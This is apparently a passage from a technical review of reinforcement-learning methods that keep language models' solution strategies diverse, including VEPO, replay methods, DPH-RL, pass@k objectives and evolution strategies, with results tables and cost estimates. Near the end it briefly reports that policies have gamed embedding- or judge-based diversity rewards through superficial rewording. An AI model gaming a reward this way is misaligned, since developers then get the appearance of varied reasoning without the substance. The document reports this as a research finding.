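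This is because attempts with the same plan tend to fail together. Suppose plan A solves a problem 90 percent of the time and plan B 10 percent. Four attempts with one randomly chosen plan succeed at least once 67 percent of the time on average, while two attempts with each plan succeed at least once 99 percent of the time. In both cases, a single attempt succeeds 50 percent of the time on average.

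A trained policy doesn't choose its strategy at random, though. If it already uses plan A for this problem, losing plan B does no harm. The test therefore probably overstates the harm from narrowing when training keeps the most reliable strategy. Narrowing hurts performance when the best strategy varies by problem and the policy can't identify which one to use.

The test also suggests replacing the reward with prompts for different plans during sampling, which requires no training. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, using four plans instead of one raised majority-vote accuracy with 16 solutions from 67.4 to 69.8 percent, and the share of problems with at least one correct solution from 84.6 to 86.7 percent. These gains are less than half the size of those with GPT-5.2's plans. Prompting may also fail on a policy that has already narrowed, as it did for Zhou and Li's late Countdown policy.

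### Strategies the model can carry out

Lee and colleagues also tried teaching a model to vary its approach. A larger model wrote three solutions to each problem in a single response, with either three different approaches or three layouts of the same approach. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on different approaches got 67.6 percent of its solutions right, compared with 55.5 percent for the model trained on different layouts. The gap was smaller for the share of problems with at least one correct solution (69.8 versus 65.8 percent), and on AIME the model trained on different approaches did slightly worse by this measure. The two models were nearly equally accurate when they wrote one ordinary solution (69.0 and 68.3 percent), so the benefit was specific to writing several solutions in a row.

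The benefit also depended on whether the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On problems where Qwen3-4B could execute several approaches, learning to vary them raised accuracy by 11.7 points. Lee and colleagues also used a stronger model to find 30 problems whose alternative approaches were beyond Qwen3-4B. On those problems, the gain was 3.5 points (confidence interval −0.4 to 7.5). The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but a smaller gain makes sense because an approach that always fails adds only wrong answers.

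### Entropy over correct solutions

Several methods protect correct solutions without scoring how similar they are. VEPO, from Fu and colleagues, adds effective entropy, the entropy term that leaves out wrong responses, to the GRPO objective with a small coefficient $\beta$. The gradient of effective entropy is

$$\nabla H_{\text{eff}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,(1+\log\pi(y))\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

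where $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong rollouts contribute nothing. A correct rollout gets an upward push of size $-(1+\log\pi(y))$, which is positive whenever the response's probability is below 37 percent, as it is for practically any long solution. Less likely solutions get a larger push. VEPO also has a training signal when every rollout in a group is correct, unlike GRPO.

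The size of the push depends mostly on wording and length. A correct solution of 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2 per token has a total log-probability of −200, so its push is 199. If it used a strategy that the policy uses 1 percent of the time instead of one that it uses 99 percent of the time, the push would be 203.6. If it were 10 percent longer, the push would be 219. For the same reason, VEPO's ideal policy spreads evenly over phrasings, which gives a strategy with more phrasings a larger share.

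Effective entropy also rises with accuracy. If $C$ is the chance of a correct response, then

$$H_{\text{eff}} = C\,H(Y\mid R=1) - C\log C.$$

VEPO's extra term is partly an additional reward for being correct. When the correct responses have 200 nats of entropy, raising accuracy from 50 to 60 percent adds about 20 nats to the term. Evening out a 99/1 split between two strategies at 50 percent accuracy adds about 0.3 nats.

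A control experiment separates the two effects. It gives every correct rollout the same extra push, whatever its probability. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was as follows, for two models that had already learned from DeepSeek R1's solutions:

| Training | 1.5B (%) | 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4 | 58.9 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 48.7 | 59.2 |
| Equal push for correct rollouts | 49.2 | 59.9 |
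| VEPO | 50.6 | 61.1 |

The equal push accounts for between a third and a half of VEPO's gain. The rest comes from favoring unlikely solutions. Dividing each solution's contribution by its length made no difference at 7 billion parameters (61.2 percent), so a preference for long responses doesn't explain the gain. VEPO's pass@32 was 1.5 points higher than GRPO's on the smaller model and 1.3 points higher on the larger. The accuracy gain was at least 1.9 points in each of three paired runs at both sizes.

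In the strategy test described earlier, Fu and colleagues took equal numbers of correct solutions from each model and grouped them by embedding distance. VEPO averaged 2.68 groups per problem and GRPO averaged 2.31, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.50 for the difference. The difference was 0.31 with another embedding model and 0.34 when they compared solutions of similar length.

VEPO's reward does not use embeddings, so the policy had no direct incentive to produce outputs that score well on this test without using more strategies. But VEPO encourages varied wording, which also affects embeddings, so some of the additional groups may be the same strategy in different words. The test also compares VEPO with GRPO, not with the starting model, so VEPO may have slowed the loss of strategies without stopping it.

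### Why lost strategies rarely return

Like diversity rewards, VEPO can only reinforce solutions that appear in the current rollouts. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* examines what happens to strategies that stop appearing, using a toy policy with 300 possible responses. Two sets of these responses are correct, and each set represents a different strategy. Even when the two strategies started with equal probability, training on groups of 8 to 32 rollouts made their probabilities diverge, because one had more successes by chance and later updates amplified the difference.

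In 832 of 900 runs, one strategy became so rare that the average group contained less than one example of it. Only 2.6 percent of those strategies rose back above that level within the next 200 updates. The toy policy has a separate logit for each response, so reinforcing one solution can't make others that use the same method more likely. A real model may therefore recover rare strategies more easily.

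### Replaying the starting model's solutions

The same paper's remedy, Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), stores solutions before training begins. The starting model attempts each problem 128 times. TAR discards the wrong attempts and keeps up to three correct ones whose embeddings are far apart. During training, it compares the current probability of each stored token with its original probability:

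$$\delta_t = \log\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

The average of these differences over a solution is $b$. If $b$ is positive, the solution has become less likely, and TAR trains the policy to imitate it with weight $1-e^{-b}$. The weight is 0.5 if the tokens are half as likely as before, on a geometric average, and 0.9 if they are a tenth as likely. It is zero if the solution is at least as likely as before. TAR also applies a similar weight to each token, which concentrates the correction on the tokens that lost the most probability.

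A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with TAR averaged 41.2 percent pass@1 and 61.1 percent pass@8 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.9 and 60.2 percent with GRPO. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, TAR's pass@1 was about the same as GRPO's and its pass@8 was 1.5 points higher. When the larger model was trained to imitate every stored solution at full strength, instead of with an adaptive weight, it barely moved from its starting point and its pass@1 was 38.5 percent rather than 41.2.

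After training with TAR, only 0 to 4 percent of the starting model's correct solutions had lost nine tenths or more of their probability. This held for solutions outside the stored set and for new problems. The test is strict, because an average drop of less than 1 percent per token is enough to cut a 300-token solution's probability by nine tenths. The TAR evaluation measured diversity only by distinct equations, word variety and embeddings, so we don't know whether TAR preserves different strategies. The three stored solutions could be three phrasings of one method. However, the policy can't exploit the embedding model, because TAR selects the stored solutions before training.

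### Divergences that keep the starting model's range

A developer can also change how the KL penalty measures distance. The usual version averages over the policy's responses, so a strategy that the policy no longer uses hardly affects it. Forward KL averages over the starting model's responses instead. Suppose the starting model uses two strategies 90 and 10 percent of the time, and training changes this to 99.9 and 0.1 percent. The usual KL is then 0.10 and the forward KL is 0.37. If the second strategy disappears, the usual KL is still only 0.11, while the forward KL becomes infinite. Jensen–Shannon divergence also takes the starting model's responses into account but stays finite, at 0.04 in this last case.

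*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPH-RL, a method based on this idea. It applies ordinary reinforcement learning to problems the starting model can't yet solve reliably. On problems the starting model already solves reliably, it uses one of these divergences to keep the policy close to a fixed set of that model's own solutions. Forward KL is lowest when the policy uses each strategy as often as the starting model does, so DPH-RL can preserve a strategy but gives the policy no incentive to use a rare one more often.

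Other papers report mixed results for DPH-RL. *DyJR* reports an average accuracy of 31.3 percent for DPH-RL and 29.8 percent for GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. On BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, DPH-RL's pass@16 was 72.4 percent, four points above GRPO's. But in TAR's experiments, DPH-RL's pass@8 was slightly below GRPO's on the smaller model and 2.1 points below it on the larger one.

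### Replaying recent solutions

DyJR draws its examples from recent training steps instead of the starting model. It samples 4,096 rollouts per step and stores some of the correct ones, up to 20 percent of the rollouts during the first 20 steps and 5 percent after that. Solutions to problems with the most successes go in first, and DyJR discards everything after eight steps. At each step it takes 512 stored solutions and compares every token's probability with its value when the policy wrote it. If the ratio is $u$, the penalty is

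$$f(u) = u\log u - (u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2},$$

a token-level version of Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero at $u=1$ and rises in both directions, so DyJR keeps old solutions available without continually making them more likely.

DyJR's effect on a token's log-probability is proportional to $u\log\frac{2u}{u+1}$, where $u$ is the token's current probability divided by its earlier probability. The upward pull is strongest when the token has fallen to about 30 percent of its earlier probability, and a sixth as strong at 1 percent. DyJR is therefore better at preserving a solution that is starting to disappear than at restoring one that is nearly gone. This fits the finding that keeping solutions for 64 steps instead of eight lowered average accuracy from 34.1 to 30.9 percent.

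*DyJR*'s 34.1 percent accuracy compares with 29.8 percent for GRPO, both averaged over three runs. Much of the gain depends on having enough solutions to replay. Accuracy was 30.4 percent when *DyJR* stored solutions only from groups in which every rollout was correct. It was 32.6 percent when *DyJR* kept its normal storage rule but used ordinary reward-based updates on the stored solutions.

In a database experiment, the researchers first taught a model to write queries in five families of solution, each with its own opening phrase. After reinforcement learning, they counted the families among 32 responses to each question. With GRPO, only one family appeared for 95 percent of questions. With DyJR, at least two appeared for 89 percent of questions, and four appeared for 27 percent.

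The difference is too large to dismiss, but the labels are crude. Two of the families imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, which is closer to a style than a method. The count also includes wrong answers and relies only on the opening phrase, so a policy could keep several openings but solve every question the same way.

For mathematics, a judge grouped 16 complete solutions to each of 50 problems by strategy. It found at least two strategies on 78 percent of problems before training, 12 percent after GRPO and 58 percent after DyJR. These counts include coherent wrong attempts, which probably inflates the starting model's figure, since that model is wrong most often. Wrong attempts are less likely to explain DyJR's lead over GRPO, because the DyJR model is more accurate. The experiment doesn't show how many of the extra strategies reach the right answer.

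### Training for pass@k

If users draw many samples, another option is to optimize pass@k itself. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Its derivative is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

A pass@k objective multiplies the ordinary gradient for each problem by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on that problem. With $k=8$, this factor is 3.83 at a success rate of 10 percent, 0.06 at 50 percent and 0.0000008 at 90 percent. Problems that the policy solves less than about 26 percent of the time therefore get more weight than usual, and problems it solves nearly every time get almost none.

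The factor depends only on the total success rate. In the earlier geometry problem, correct solutions using coordinates and those using similar triangles get the same factor, so the more common strategy is still reinforced nine times as much. However, a pass@k objective stops reinforcing successes once a problem is mostly solved, which leaves less time for further narrowing.

A pass@k objective can also reward a policy for keeping two strategies when it can't tell which one a problem needs. Suppose that in a class of similar-looking problems, 60 percent can be solved only with strategy A and the rest only with strategy B, and each strategy always works where it applies. The best policy for single attempts always uses A, and solves 60 percent of the problems however many samples it draws. The best policy for pass@8 uses A in 51 percent of its attempts, which gives a pass@8 of 99.6 percent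 but lowers pass@1 to 50 percent. A pass@k objective therefore suits users who have a checker to pick out a correct sample, and can lower accuracy for everyone else, although it slightly raised single-sample accuracy in Hu, Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

### Exploring with a separate model

A diversity reward changes the model that users will rely on. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, avoid this by training two copies of the model. The first, called the explorer, earns a bonus for unfamiliar correct solutions. To measure familiarity, a small network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network from the explorer's hidden states. It predicts poorly on solutions unlike those it has learned from, so the bonus grows with the prediction error.

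The second copy, the student, never receives this bonus. A filter removes the explorer's wrong, overlong and repetitive solutions and keeps only the shortest remaining one for each problem. The student learns to imitate up to 500 of these solutions, then trains with correctness as its only reward. It can then serve as the starting point for another round. The next table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

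| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4 | 73.8 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3 | 76.2 |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 |
| Explorer and student, several rounds | 51.8 | 83.0 |

All the trained models received 300 reinforcement learning updates, except in the longer DAPO run. Adding the bonus directly to DAPO slightly lowered both scores and left performance on general-knowledge and instruction-following tests below the starting model's. Punjwani and Goldblum argue that a mathematics reward can neither detect nor repair such damage.

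Since the student is trained on one solution per problem, it doesn't directly learn two ways to solve the same problem. It may learn different methods from different problems and later apply them more widely. Over successive rounds, the student's wording became less varied, while its accuracy and the paper's measure of semantic diversity rose. The large gain in pass@64 is good evidence that the student can solve more problems, but pass@64 doesn't measure how many strategies it uses.

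### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies explore by changing a model's weights instead of sampling different tokens from one policy. Each update creates $N$ copies of the model and adds different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each. The copies attempt the training problems, and the algorithm moves the original weights toward the noise that earned higher rewards:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

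Here $z_i$ is the standardized reward of copy $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. There is no gradient for individual tokens.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO using equal compute. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, average pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.7 percent to 52.9 with GRPO and 49.9 with evolution strategies. Pass@32 rose from 77.4 percent to 78.0 with GRPO and 78.9 with evolution strategies. Using evolution strategies for the first half of training and GRPO for the second gave a pass@1 of 52.3 percent and a pass@32 of 79.2. The difference in pass@32 was larger for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K, whose average over six tasks went from 78.6 percent to 77.0 with GRPO and 80.4 with evolution strategies.

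In their theoretical explanation, the noisy copies have different success rates, so attempts from different copies are less likely to fail together, as with attempts that follow different plans. But users get only one model, and Ba and colleagues prove that the population's advantage carries over to it only if the update preserves enough of that advantage.

A simpler possibility is that evolution strategies narrowed the model less because they learned less. They raised pass@1 by less than half as much as GRPO did on the reasoning model, and they slightly lowered average pass@1 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Comparing the two methods at equal pass@1 would help separate these explanations. The sequence that ended with GRPO is encouraging because it kept most of GRPO's accuracy, but it did not help the Llama model, whose pass@32 fell to 76.5 percent.

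### Choosing a remedy

For users who read a single answer, a developer should choose the method with the best pass@1, regardless of its effect on the diversity of strategies. Drawing more samples helps only if there is a way to select among them. In Lee and colleagues' test, Llama's 16 solutions from four plans included a correct one on 77.0 percent of problems, but majority voting got only 57.4 percent right. A perfect checker would add almost 20 points over majority voting. Going from one plan to four added 7.7 points to the share of problems with a correct solution, so improving selection may help more than increasing diversity.

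The next question is whether the problems have several strategies that the model can carry out. Almost no GSM8K problems passed Lee and colleagues' filter, so a diversity reward on a similar set would reward almost nothing but rewording. Running the filter on 7,500 problems cost about $110 in judging fees, or 1.5 cents each.

If several strategies exist, the developer can compare the starting and trained models using equal numbers of correct solutions per problem, together with pass@k. The result points to different remedies:

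| What changed during training | What to try |
|---|---|
| Token entropy fell, but strategies and pass@k held steady | Nothing, since the policy probably lost errors or wording |
| Pass@k fell on hard problems, but strategies held steady elsewhere | A pass@k objective, or clipping and entropy control |
| Correct strategies are becoming rare | VEPO, or replay of recent solutions |
| Strategies have disappeared from the rollouts | Replay of the starting model's solutions |
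| The starting model never had the strategies | A separate explorer, or solutions from another model |

An explicit diversity reward belongs in the third row, because it needs rare strategies that still appear in the rollouts. It also needs a similarity signal that stays reliable while the policy optimizes against it. In some domains a script can compute that signal, for example by checking which solver an optimization program calls or which operations a Countdown solution uses. For mathematics written in ordinary language, the signal usually comes from embeddings or a judge, and policies have learned to exploit both with superficial variation. VEPO and replay are safer first choices there, because they don't reward the policy for looking different.

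These methods need a moderate amount of extra computation. VEPO made each training step 9.8 percent slower, but it reached GRPO's final accuracy in less total time. DyJR's steps took about as long as GRPO's. TAR does most of its extra computation before training, when it generates 128 attempts at each of 7,500 problems, or 960,000 solutions in total.

The cost of judging depends on how often the judge runs. Lee and colleagues paid $7 to sort up to 9,600 solutions. At that rate, judging all 102,400 rollouts in one of their 100-step runs would cost roughly $75, and judging a run of DyJR's size, with 4,096 rollouts per step for 240 steps, would cost about $720. The real cost would be higher, because these are bulk prices for jobs that can wait, and a judge inside a training loop has to return results immediately. With any of these methods, a developer still needs to check with a held-out judge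 whether the strategies are still there, which would cost about $70 for ten checkpoints.
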